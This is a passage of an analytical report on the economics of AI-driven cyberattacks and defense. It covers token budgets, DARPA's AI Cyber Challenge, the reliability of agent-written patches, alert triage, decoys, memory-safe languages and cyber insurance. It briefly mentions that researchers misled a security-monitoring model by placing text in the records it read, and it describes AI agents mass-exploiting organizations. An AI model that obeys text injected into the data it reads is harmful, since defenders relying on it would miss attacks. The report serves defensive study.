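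Developers can avoid the patch gap by searching code for flaws before they release it. A flaw fixed before release needs no later patch that attackers could study. Breunig expects this search to become a standard phase of software development, in which agents look for exploits until the budget runs out.

### Do defenders have to outspend attackers?

Breunig argues that defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers spend using them: "You win by paying more." Breunig compares this to cryptocurrency systems in which computers compete by doing more calculations. On this view, cheaper tokens don't help defenders because attackers can buy more too, so what an exploit is worth to attackers determines how much defenders have to spend.

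Breunig's evidence was that models kept making progress up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. But in AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, so progress can continue even as returns diminish steeply.

The effect of outspending attackers depends on how much of the code defenders have already searched. Suppose there are 100 equally easy-to-find flaws, and one unit of searching has a 63 percent chance of finding each one. After *n* units, about *e*^(−*n*) of the flaws remain unfound.

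| Illustrative search effort | Defenders spend | Attackers spend | Zero-days attackers hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, equal spending | 0.1 units | 0.1 units | 8.6 |
| Sparse, defenders spend twice as much | 0.2 units | 0.1 units | 7.8 |
| Dense, attackers spend twice as much | 3 units | 6 units | 5.0 |

When searching is sparse, doubling the defenders' budget hardly helps. When it is dense, attackers hold fewer zero-days even though they spend twice as much as defenders. The total amount of searching matters more than how it is split between the two sides. But five zero-days can still be enough for a break-in, and defenders would need about 4.6 units to leave fewer than one flaw unfound on average.

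Some flaws are beyond any current model, however long it searches. For this reason, antirez argues against the comparison with cryptocurrency, where enough computing power always solves the puzzle. Breunig's rule works best when a model can still find many more flaws but each takes a lot of searching.

Defenders can also eliminate a whole class of flaws. Some programming languages, for example, prevent most errors in which a program reads or overwrites the wrong part of memory. Rewriting a program in such a language may be expensive, but the cost doesn't depend on how many tokens attackers spend looking for those errors.

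When attackers target only one firm, the firm can usually afford to outspend them. An attacker who could gain $10,000 from the firm in the example has no reason to spend more than that, while the firm could lose $400,000. But if the same flaw exposes 1,000 such firms, attackers could justify spending up to $10 million to find it, far more than any one firm would pay to stop them.

The firms can match that sum by contributing $10,000 each. Willison (2026) makes this point about open-source software, where tokens that anyone spends to secure a program benefit everyone who uses it. That is a reason to keep using shared programs even when an AI model could write a private replacement cheaply. Breunig adds that attackers have more reason to search widely used programs for flaws, so both attackers and defenders have more to gain or lose when a program is shared.

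Sharing the cost works only if firms pay. Suppose a $20,000 search would save each of the 1,000 firms $100 in expected losses. The search is worth $100,000 to them together, but no firm would buy it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay for it.

### Why firms spend less than society would want

A firm has less reason to spend on security when part of the damage falls on others. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains how Gordon and colleagues later extended the Gordon–Loeb model by adding these externalities to the firm's own loss. If a breach costs the example firm $400,000 and others a further $200,000, the ceiling on spending at a 30 percent chance of a breach rises from $44,100 to $66,200. In the case where $10,000 halves the risk, the best spending is about $32,400 for society and $24,600 for the firm.

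The difference can be much larger when attackers respond. Suppose each halving of the agent's success rate costs $140,000. Deterring the agent then costs $359,000, more than the firm's expected loss of $334,000, so the firm spends nothing. If a breach also costs others $100,000, the total expected loss is $417,000, and deterrence is worth its cost to society.

Many firms underspend even by their own standards. In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40 percent of businesses used two-factor authentication, which usually costs little. Murphy and Stone think these firms expect few attacks or little damage from them. Until recently, that was a reasonable expectation for many firms, because human attackers had better targets.

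Firms may be slow to notice that a breach has become more likely. According to Murphy and Stone, they tend to raise security spending sharply only after a successful attack. If a firm's yearly chance of a breach rises from 10 to 30 percent, it still has a 49 percent chance of avoiding one for the next two years. If it does, it will have no reason from its own experience to spend more during that time.

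Firms may sometimes spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on protecting one another. If a burglar alarm only sends the burglar next door, the neighborhood gains nothing. Bono argues that a firm's security spending can likewise divert attackers to other firms when attackers choose the most profitable target. But AI agents weaken this effect when they let an attacker afford to attack every profitable target.

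Firms also have too little reason to share information about attacks. In Bono's model, a defender protecting many systems can keep up with attackers if signs of an attack on one system help it detect attacks on the others. Without that help, a fixed budget spread over more and more systems eventually protects none of them well. The same signs would help other firms, but the firm that collects them gets only part of the benefit. Bono derives the effect of shared signs mathematically, but the claim about how firms divide their spending is an informal extension of the model.

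## Can defensive AI restore the balance?

Firms might underspend less on security if it cost less. AI has already made finding flaws cheaper for both defenders and attackers. Its effect on the balance between them depends on how much it also cuts the cost of repairing flaws, catching intruders and writing software with fewer flaws.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, the largest public contest in automated software repair, ended in August 2025 after two years. It was run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. For the final, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Each of the seven finalists' systems had about 143 hours to find and patch them without human help.

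Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the contest's data, count 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

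DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including those that only prove a flaw exists or give a verdict on someone else's report. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,650 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that DARPA counts as patched.

That figure is high because seven teams did much of the same work. The winner, Team Atlanta, used about $103,000 of its computing and model budgets and correctly matched at least 34 flaws with working patches, or about $3,000 per flaw. That $3,000 covered finding the flaw, proving it was real and writing the fix, and it would buy about 42 hours of a security engineer's time at $72 an hour. The system was therefore probably competitive with people in 2025, but not far cheaper.

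Ordinary engineering problems held the systems back as much as the models' limits did. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through. Every team failed to patch the same nine flaws, which simple agents could patch in the laboratory. In one case, Team Atlanta's system spent most of the 30 minutes it allowed per flaw compiling a very large program.

DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. That is at most $17,000 of prize money per vulnerability, though the teams also had to work with the software's maintainers.

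### How often is an automated patch wrong?

Automatic checks usually rerun the input that revealed a flaw, to see whether the patched program still crashes, and then run the program's existing tests, but a bad patch can pass both. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to two simple agents running on an early 2025 model. Two people reviewed the patches that passed the automatic checks and rejected 38 percent of those from Claude Code and 46 percent of those from the other agent.

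Newer models still have this problem. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 patching tasks. It moved real flaws into newer versions of the same programs, so that agents couldn't just recall the original fix, and used flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) used 112 past bugs and ran the tests the original developers had written for their own fixes.

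| Test | Passed the basic check | Passed the stricter check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: Claude Code with an early 2025 model | 84% | 52% | Review by two people |
| Le and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 61% | Original developers' tests |
| Shen and colleagues: top three agents | Over 97% | About half | More crashing inputs, and comparison with a correct patch |

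These tests probably understate how well agents would do in ordinary use. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult flaws, and a patch can fail the developers' tests by making a safe choice that the developers didn't make. Agents have also improved since Claude Sonnet 4.0, which passed only 44 percent of the developers' tests.

A typical bad patch treats the symptom of a bug rather than its cause. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, an error in one component caused a crash in another. An agent added a check where the crash occurred but didn't fix the original error. Similar commands could still read memory they shouldn't, and others silently gave wrong answers. A larger budget doesn't reliably help. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks in PatchBench, however much they spent.

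People also write incomplete patches, such as PaperCut's first one. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. The tests of agents used harder or stricter criteria, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but agents still seem less reliable than people at writing patches.

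For now, someone has to review the patches that AI agents write. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the two simple agents used $341 of model time and produced 64 correct patches between them. The review took two person-weeks, or $5,760 at $72 an hour. Each correct patch therefore cost about $5 in model use and $90 in labor.

OpenAI reports far fewer failures in its own repairs. *The defender's window is closing* describes an effort in which agents wrote all the patches and the company rolled back 0.53 percent of them, or about one in 190. The agents could test each patch on a running copy of the service, and people reviewed important changes, so these patches may well have been better than those in the benchmarks. But a rollback rate mostly counts patches that broke something, and it misses those that left the flaw in place without anyone noticing. OpenAI also sells the tools it used, so it has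 a commercial interest in reporting good results.

Results are more mixed when the agent's operator doesn't own the code. Open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from Google's CodeMender by October 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. Maintainers accepted 69 percent of the patches from Patch the Planet, a program OpenAI founded with the security company Trail of Bits, but only 24 percent of the 2,118 flaws it reported have been fixed. Across several programs that send reports in bulk, including Anthropic's, the share fixed ranges from 5 to 26 percent. The share is 94 percent for Google's Big Sleep, which has sent only 87 reports.

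These programs report different flaws, so how they send reports may not explain the gap. Still, three large software makers have scanned their own products, where no patch has to wait for a volunteer, and now ship many times more fixes than before.

### Attacking one's own systems

Defenders can also use AI agents to attack their own systems. In the exercise that Crosley mentions, AISI did this for two weeks on a copy of its own platform, and it described the results in July 2026. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. For under £150, one model found a five-step attack that would have let any user reach other users' data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* says that routine review would probably have missed it.

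Tokens for all the models cost less than £1,000 (about $1,300) in total. One engineer working the full two weeks would have cost $5,760, more than four times as much, and AISI used staff from three teams.

Asking a model to read the source code needed almost no preparation, but it took the most human time overall. This method produced the most reports labeled "high" or "critical", and only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort them. Many described flaws that were less serious than their labels suggested, or that another part of the system already blocked. Some described deliberate design choices.

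Having an agent attempt the attack took longer to set up but gave more conclusive results. A working attack proves that the flaw is real, so people have less to check. OpenAI found something similar when its agents tried to reproduce suspected flaws on running services. They succeeded with 19.5 percent of them, and OpenAI reports that only 0.81 percent of findings were false alarms after this step.

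British government departments tried this on a larger scale. Nine organizations spent a month scanning their public code and found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about $41 per weakness, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that attackers had used any of the 407. The Centre reports that agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could check them, although the cost of checking would be manageable. If a person spent 30 minutes on each finding, it would cost $36, nearly as much as the tokens.

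### Alerts and decoys

AI could save even more labor in monitoring, where the average team in Vectra's survey had to ignore two-thirds of its alerts. If an agent used 200,000 tokens to investigate an alert, at the $0.85 per million tokens that AISI's runs cost, each investigation would cost 17 cents, compared with $12 for ten minutes of an analyst's time. Investigating all 4,484 of the average team's daily alerts would cost about $278,000 a year, less than half the price of keeping one analyst on duty around the clock.

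Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence that agents do this well as weak. In a vendor's own study of Microsoft's Security Copilot, 80 percent of the threats the system reported over 120 days were real, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks it missed. In one scenario from another study, AI missed at least 40 percent of the alerts that came from attacks. In a third study, researchers misled a model by placing text in the records it was reading.

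Even a poor agent might improve on what many teams do now. Suppose an agent examines every alert and catches only 60 percent of the real attacks. A team that investigates a random third of its alerts catches at most 33 percent, even if it never makes a mistake, though real analysts choose better than at random. An agent's mistakes are also likely to follow a pattern, so an attacker who finds something the agent overlooks can exploit it repeatedly.

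In the earlier example of repeated tries, the attacker had a 21 percent chance of eventually getting in when the chance of detection after each failure was 20 percent. If AI raised the chance of detection to 50 percent, the attacker's chance would fall to just under 10 percent.

Defenders can also catch intruders with decoys, which are fake machines, files or passwords that no employee has any reason to use. Anyone who touches one is probably an intruder. Decoys can waste an attacker's effort too, but this matters little if the attacker is using an AI agent, because tokens are so cheap. If half the machines on a network were decoys that the agent couldn't recognize, its token bill might double from $50 to $100.

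Decoys are more useful as alarms. If an intruder visits ten different machines at random on a network with 100 real machines and ten decoys, the chance of touching at least one decoy is 63 percent. Agents that try everything may be especially easy to catch this way. In AISI's exercise, the more advanced monitoring system detected an agent's repeated attempts to assume credentials. An agent that learned to recognize decoys would avoid setting off these alarms.

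### Removing whole classes of flaws

Preventing vulnerabilities avoids much of the work of patching and monitoring. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 defenses and found strong evidence for only one, memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors. Android's developers adopted these languages for new code, and memory errors fell from 76 percent of the system's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20 percent in 2025.

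Old code is harder to fix. Language models have so far translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C, the language of much older software, into safe Rust. curl has about 240,000 lines. If an engineer could check an illustrative 100 translated lines an hour, checking a translation would cost about $173,000 for curl and $3.5 million for Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines. The cost is trivial when spread over curl's billions of installations, but a small project would have to find the money.

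Formal verification proves mathematically that a program cannot do certain things. It used to take so much expert labor that few projects tried it. Anthropic reports that language models helped prove that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries cannot crash, although only for inputs of limited size. Failures in verified programs have mostly occurred where they interact with unverified ones, so a proof about one component doesn't make the whole system safe.

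Defenders can also remove or isolate code without rewriting it. In one study, stripping unneeded features from an operating system's core removed 50 to 85 percent of the code exposed to attack. Anthropic used a model to cut a fifth of the code that strangers can reach in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines. Chrome now keeps each website in a separate process, and reports of one kind of flaw fell from nine to two in six months.

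A less tested idea is to give customers different versions of a program, so that an exploit for one version won't work on the others. AI makes the extra versions cheap to write, but they tend to contain the same mistakes. In one benchmark, three AI-written versions provided 43 percent of the benefit that fully independent versions would have.

None of the studies behind Lbath and colleagues' grades tested a defense against an AI attacker. This gap is serious for alert handling, because an AI agent may behave differently from the human intruders that monitoring systems are built to detect. It matters much less for memory safety, because removing a class of flaw from a program prevents any attacker, human or AI, from exploiting it.

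### Can defenders afford to cover everything?

Forecasts about who will benefit differ mainly over timing. The National Academies expect AI to help attackers more in the near term, partly because it makes sophisticated exploits easier to produce. They think AI could fundamentally strengthen defense in the longer term if investment and coordination continue. Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues that the internet could become safer than it has ever been if companies act decisively.

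Withers disputes the idea that progress will naturally favor defense. In 2025, *Tipping the Scales* argued that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, partly because most automated security tools needed little computing power. It warned that this would change if the strongest models kept getting more expensive to run, because defenders need to use them across all their systems, while attackers need them only for the parts they choose to target.

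Token prices have since fallen, but the price of human labor has not fallen similarly. The next table shows how this affects Withers's argument. In this example, a defender searches 1,000 components for flaws, and an engineer spends an hour checking the results for each. An attacker searches ten components. The two prices are AISI's for a long run with Opus 4.6 and with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the other figures are illustrative.

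| | $85 per run | $1.19 per run |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's model use | $85,000 | $1,190 |
| Defender's labor | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Defender's total | $157,000 | $73,190 |
| Attacker's model use | $850 | $12 |
| Defender's total divided by attacker's | 185 | About 6,150 |

Cheaper tokens cut the defender's bill by more than half, which answers much of Withers's concern about the cost of models. The defender's spending relative to the attacker's gets far worse, because almost all of the remaining cost is labor that the attacker doesn't need. But this ratio doesn't measure the offense-defense balance, because once the defender has searched everything and fixed what it found, a second attacker who runs the same search adds nothing to the defender's bill. The defender has to pay again when the code changes or a better model appears.

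The table also assumes the attacker knows which ten components to search. An attacker who doesn't may have to search hundreds. Much of the software a firm runs is also used by others, and its maker can search it once for every customer. Withers's argument is strongest for a firm's own programs and settings, which nobody else will check.

Defenders can also give an agent a running copy of the system and, unless the software is open source, code that outsiders can't read. Public records suggest that this access helps. Lbath and colleagues found that from January to October 2026, software makers and projects published 2.8 times as many vulnerabilities in their own products as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, that number never grew more than 1.3-fold in a year. Reports from third parties grew only 1.6-fold in the 2026 period.

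The records don't yet clearly show either the near-term harm or the long-term benefit. Among flaws that attackers were known to exploit within 90 days of publication, the median time to CISA's listing stayed between two and five days every year from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be coping with many more flaws at the same pace, or that attackers may not yet be using AI widely, but the records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

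### A head start for some

OpenAI argues that defenders can use the strongest models before attackers get open-weight models of similar ability. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the strongest models by 4 to 7 months. Whether this is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can develop and install patches for the vulnerabilities they find.

Suppose a software maker finds a flaw on the first day of the head start, and attackers find it as soon as an open-weight model catches up. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, has seen median repair times of 96 to 119 days every year since 2016. The table uses 110 days for a typical maker and 20 days for a fast one, which is about how long Chrome takes to fix flaws that outsiders report with AI. Once the patch is released, half of the machines still without it install it every 55 days, as in Verizon's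 data.

| Time to write and release the fix | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days | 86% | 27% |
| 20 days | 28% | 9% |

A typical software maker would use up most of a four-month head start before its customers could install a fix. A fast one could protect most of its customers in that time, and automatic updates would protect more.

Only some defenders get the head start. OpenAI kept its specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber model on limited release, according to ITPro, and CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners had access. Anthropic also gave access to its own model to only a few dozen organizations at first. These restrictions keep the models from attackers for a time, though the National Academies doubt that the restrictions can last.

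Organizations without access still benefit when a partner fixes software they use. They get no such help with programs they wrote themselves, products with few customers, or mistakes in their network setup. A hospital that wrote its own booking system may have to wait for a comparable open-weight model.

But the hospital can start without the best model. Every model in AISI's exercise found something worth fixing, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that many models near the frontier scan code about equally well if people organize the work properly. In 2026, 70 percent of the credits for finding vulnerabilities went to people who had never received one, which suggests that useful tools have spread well beyond the selected partners.

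Skilled staff remain harder to obtain than scans. An organization with no security engineer could buy a scan for a few thousand dollars and have nobody to judge which findings matter, whereas OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to its security effort.

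## Can insurance restore the balance?

A firm that can't hire a security engineer can still buy insurance. A cyber policy covers some or all of the cost of a breach in return for a yearly premium. Insurance spreads losses, so the firm pays a predictable sum instead of risking one that could ruin it. Insurers can also reward good security by charging careful firms less or refusing to cover careless ones.

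Insurance changes the balance between attack and defense only by rewarding good security. Suppose the mid-sized firm in the earlier examples has a 2 percent yearly chance of a $400,000 breach. Covering the whole loss would cost an insurer $8,000 a year on average. Claims took 53 cents of each dollar of US cyber insurance premiums in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). At that ratio, the firm would pay a premium of about $15,000 a year. The policy might save it from bankruptcy, but it wouldn't change the costs, chance of success or potential $10,000 gain for an attacker using an AI agent.

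### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance can make attacks easier by giving firms less reason to protect themselves, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, a firm with a 30 percent chance of a breach did best to spend $24,600 on security. If an insurer covers three-quarters of the loss for a fixed premium, the firm itself loses only $100,000 in a breach and does best to spend $7,300. Its chance of a breach is then 17 percent instead of 8.7 percent.

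An insurer can correct this if it cuts the premium by as much as the firm's security saves in claims, but it has to know how good that security is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that incentives are distorted when insurers can't fully observe the chance of an accident or the customer's efforts to prevent one.

The same ignorance leads to adverse selection, in which the firms most likely to have a breach are the most eager to buy insurance. Suppose half of all firms have a 1 percent chance of a $400,000 breach and half have a 3 percent chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge every firm at least $8,000 to cover expected claims, twice what a safer firm expects to lose. If the safer firms stop buying, the insurer has to charge the rest at least $12,000.

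### Discounts and conditions

In theory, insurers could solve both problems by inspecting their customers. Woods and Moore (2019), in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, looked at what insurers did in practice. They interviewed nine underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, and reviewed earlier studies. One of those studies found that 45 percent of the pricing formulas filed with US regulators did not include information security.

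Insurers offered discounts for good security, but they were small. A 10 percent discount on the example firm's premium would save it $1,500, enough to pay for about 21 hours of a security engineer's time. Woods and Moore add that discounts mostly went to firms that already had good security, and compare them to cheap cinema tickets for students, which don't persuade anyone to go to university.

Policies also rarely made coverage depend on basic precautions such as installing patches. In one exception, an insurer refused to pay a hospital group because the group had used factory-default settings and software too old to receive patches, contrary to its application. The common reaction was that the group should have negotiated the terms requiring such precautions out of its contract.

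Woods and Moore blame competition for much of this. Brokers, who arrange most policies, steered customers toward the insurers with the least demanding applications, so insurers with stricter ones lost business. Brokers also earn a percentage of the premium, so they have more reason to negotiate for broad coverage than for a low price with strict conditions. Insurers could have prevented this decline in standards by agreeing on common requirements, but that would probably have broken competition law.

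Help after a breach worked better. All the underwriters thought providing lawyers, investigators and other specialists reduced losses. Such help limits the damage from an attack but doesn't keep the attacker out.

Ransomware then made lax underwriting expensive. When attacks began to surge in 2019, insurers raised prices, applied stricter standards and narrowed coverage, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that this response ended the race to the bottom and made room for insurers that can price risk accurately and push customers toward better security.

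Insurers now pay more attention to how quickly customers can patch flaws, detect intruders and respond to them, according to Airmic, a British association of risk managers. These tasks become more urgent as exploits get cheaper. But the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington research institute, told the Treasury that the insurance market still does little to improve security. Gallagher (2026) explains in *Is the Cyber Insurance Market Broken?* that the institute found most insurers rely on applicants' descriptions of their own security and don't hold them to those descriptions when they make a claim. However, security chiefs reported that insurers' questions helped them win larger budgets.

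### Do insurers' requirements reduce claims?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that the best-performing quarter of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups had loss ratios 29 percent below the market's on average. It credits their careful choice of customers, the security measures they require and their advice on preventing losses, and argues that accurate pricing alone can't explain so large a gap.

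The gap in loss ratios is weak evidence that the requirements work. An insurer that chooses safer customers has fewer claims without making anyone safer. It can also lower its loss ratio by raising prices. If premiums double and claims stay the same, a ratio of 70 percent falls to 35 percent. Luck matters too, because a few enormous claims can decide which insurers rank in the best quarter.

Better evidence would compare similar firms with and without a security measure, such as a second login check. Insurers have the records to do this, but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told the Treasury that evidence linking specific measures to fewer claims had not emerged as hoped. Insurers that sell security services with their policies also have a commercial interest in showing that those services work.

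The insurer Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) shows that the frequency of claims in Europe and the UK reached a five-year low among mid-sized and large businesses but rose sharply among smaller ones. This fits Surnow's prediction that attackers will turn to small firms, but it could also result from stricter requirements for large customers or a change in which small firms buy insurance.

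### Who pays the ransom?

Insurance that covers ransoms may also make attacks more profitable. Many older policies excluded ransoms, but Woods and Moore found that insurers had begun adapting their policies as ransomware spread. Critics argue that criminals attack more when they expect an insurer to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives this as one reason scholars doubt that insurance reduces harm.

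Suppose insurance doubled what the attacker gains from the example firm, to $20,000. The AI agent's expected profit per attempt would rise from $415 to $915, and the firm would have to block almost 99.6 percent of attempts to deter it, up from 99.15 percent.

However, many victims would pay a ransom even without insurance. If paying $10,000 would prevent a tenth of a $400,000 loss, a firm would save $30,000 by paying with its own money. Insurance makes the most difference when the victim couldn't otherwise afford the ransom. It may also reduce payments, because insurers want to keep their costs down and can send specialists to restore the victim's files.

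To settle the dispute, a comparison of how often insured and uninsured victims pay would have to match firms by size and by the quality of their backups, because insured firms tend to be larger and have more money.

Even when paying a ransom is cheapest for the victim and its insurer, the money can finance attacks on others. An insurer with a tenth of the market, for example, bears only about a tenth of the cost of those later attacks. Insurers therefore have too little reason to refuse to cover ransoms. If one did refuse, its customers could still pay with their own money unless paying were illegal.

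### A thousand policies and one shared flaw

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of a $400,000 claim, expects 20 claims a year, costing $8 million. If the claims are independent, the insurer will receive more than 32 of them, costing about $13 million or more, in only about one year in 200.

Now suppose that half the risk comes from one product that 100 of the customers use. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that the product fails for all of them at once, which would cost $40 million. The other half of the risk remains independent and costs $4 million a year on average.

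| Illustrative figures | Independent claims | Half the risk from a shared product |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $8 million | $8 million |
| Typical year | $8 million | $4 million |
| Very bad year | $13 million | $44 million |
| Chance of a very bad year | About 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |
| Very bad year divided by average, 1,000 policies | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Very bad year divided by average, 10,000 policies | 1.2 | 5.5 |

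Selling more policies makes independent claims more predictable, but it doesn't do the same for losses from the shared product if new customers use that product at the same rate. If the insurer collects $12 million in premiums, it needs another $1 million in reserve to survive a very bad year when claims are independent, and another $32 million with the shared product. If investors want a 10 percent yearly return on that reserve, the price of each policy rises by $100 in the first case and $3,200 in the second.

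Shared risk is also easy to overlook. An insurer that judged the risk by its last five years of claims would have a 59 percent chance of seeing no failure. It would then estimate claims at $4 million a year and might charge half of what it should.

AI agents push insurers toward the second case because the agents can attack every vulnerable customer before the customers react. If human attackers can break into one of the 100 customers a day and every customer patches within ten days, the attackers break into about ten. Agents could break into all 100 on the first day. In the PaperCut campaign, agents broke into 78 organizations in the first hour of the mass attack, although they took full control of few networks.

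Agents also make it worthwhile to attack programs with few users, which would add smaller, more independent losses. Insurers can cover many small losses by charging more, but one flaw in a popular product could bankrupt them. Gallagher notes that three operating systems dominate desktop computing and three companies dominate cloud computing. An insurer therefore has few ways to avoid exposure to them. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, face the same problem because their other clients' customers use the same products.

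### The market in late 2026

Judging by their prices, insurers seem little worried about AI. Cyber insurance rates fell 4 percent worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, the 13th consecutive quarterly decline, according to figures from the broker Marsh in Hemenway's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (2026). In the United States, rates were flat after a long fall. The reinsurer Swiss Re attributes the greater stability there to pressure on insurers' profits.

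Falling prices are some evidence that insurers don't expect a surge in claims soon. But most policies last only a year, so prices are weak evidence about later risks. Insurers also have more capacity than customers want, and competition for customers may keep prices below what the risk justifies. Cheap insurance may also weaken insurers' influence over security. Woods and Moore found that underwriters wanted a tighter market so that they could ask tougher questions.

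Swiss Re expects worldwide cyber insurance premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026, as Mixides (2026) reports in *Swiss Re sees cyber insurance growth opportunity*. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that businesses and public institutions lose $200 billion each year. If 53 percent of premiums went to claims, insurers would cover only about 4 percent of those losses. Small firms are the least likely to have coverage.

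| Size of firm | Share with cyber insurance | Expected premiums in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | 5–10% | $4.9 billion, including small firms |
| Small | 10–20% | Included above |
| Mid-sized | 40–50% | $4.1 billion |
| Large | 60–70% | $7.4 billion |

Insurers therefore have no influence over most of the small firms that cheap attacks now put at risk. Uptake may be rising in the United States, where the number of policies grew about 34 percent in 2025 and premiums nearly 11 percent, according to Fitch Ratings figures in *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026). But Insurance Journal reports that total premiums were roughly flat once the rating agency AM Best accounted for business that one insurer had moved to the US from abroad.

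When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, insurers reconsidered what their policies cover before they reconsidered prices, according to *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026). They mainly feared that faster discovery of flaws would lead to many claims at once. In Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?*, the head of cyber risk at the insurer Beazley took some comfort from the cost of running such models, which he said limited attackers' use of them. He acknowledged that this could change, and it soon did when the PaperCut operator used a cheap open-weight model.

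In September, Swiss Re still described AI-related claims as limited. In November, the insurer Coalition warned that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Coalition*. Coalition had earlier called Mythos a real turning point but said it did not make cyber risk uninsurable. Coalition has a commercial reason to take both positions, because it sells cyber insurance and needs customers to see the risk as serious but insurable.

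Many new AI exclusions concern failures of a customer's own AI rather than attacks by someone else's. According to the law firm Fenwick, a standard exclusion introduced in January 2026 for injury and property damage caused by generative AI applies to general liability policies, not cyber policies. Some cyber policies cap AI claims at a low sum. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000.

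Researchers at RAND, a research institute, examined insurers' regulatory filings and found that most policies don't mention AI losses, as Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Swiss Re thinks many existing cyber policies would cover such losses anyway, because an AI model may count as a computer system. But when a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer and the policyholder could still end up in an expensive dispute over whether it covers a loss.

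Exclusions for widespread or state-backed attacks could matter more to victims of AI agents. Some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, and the U.S. Treasury reports that experts expect broader exclusions for government-backed attacks. These exclusions protect insurers from correlated losses by leaving customers to bear them. A firm may also not know whether it is covered until investigators establish who attacked it, which can take months.

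### A government backstop

Governments can borrow to cover a loss that would bankrupt private insurers. The United States already backs insurers against terrorism losses. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for eligible types of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, with total losses under the program capped at $100 billion.

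Many cyber policies are eligible for the federal terrorism insurance program, but an ordinary ransomware attack would not qualify as terrorism, however many firms it hit. The government has not certified any attack as terrorism since the program began in 2002.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies therefore proposes a separate program for cyberattacks that affect many firms at once. Insurers would pay losses up to a set amount and a share of everything above it. The government would pay the remainder up to a cap and recover the money later through a surcharge on all cyber policies. For illustration, if the insurer in the shared-product example paid the first $15 million and 20 percent of the rest, it would pay $20.8 million in the year with $44 million in losses, and the government would pay $23.2 million. The insurer could then hold a much smaller reserve and charge lower premiums.

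Supporters of a federal backstop argue that private insurers and reinsurers can't solve the problem because they all depend on the same few technologies. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, also called for a cyber backstop outside the terrorism program (Friedman, 2025, *House Homeland Security Chair Garbarino identifies need to create federal backstop*). The proposal would require participating insurers to share anonymous data on incidents, and that data could provide the missing evidence about which security measures work.

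Skeptics of a government backstop cite the burden on taxpayers and the lack of data for designing one, according to CyberScoop. Woods and Moore also question whether there is a shortage of coverage. The terrorism program responded to insurers' refusal to cover terrorism, but Woods and Moore found that cyber insurance lacked buyers, which a backstop can't fix. They also mention the objection that taxpayers would be rescuing companies that had neglected basic patching. The 2017 NotPetya attack, for example, spread through a flaw that already had a patch.

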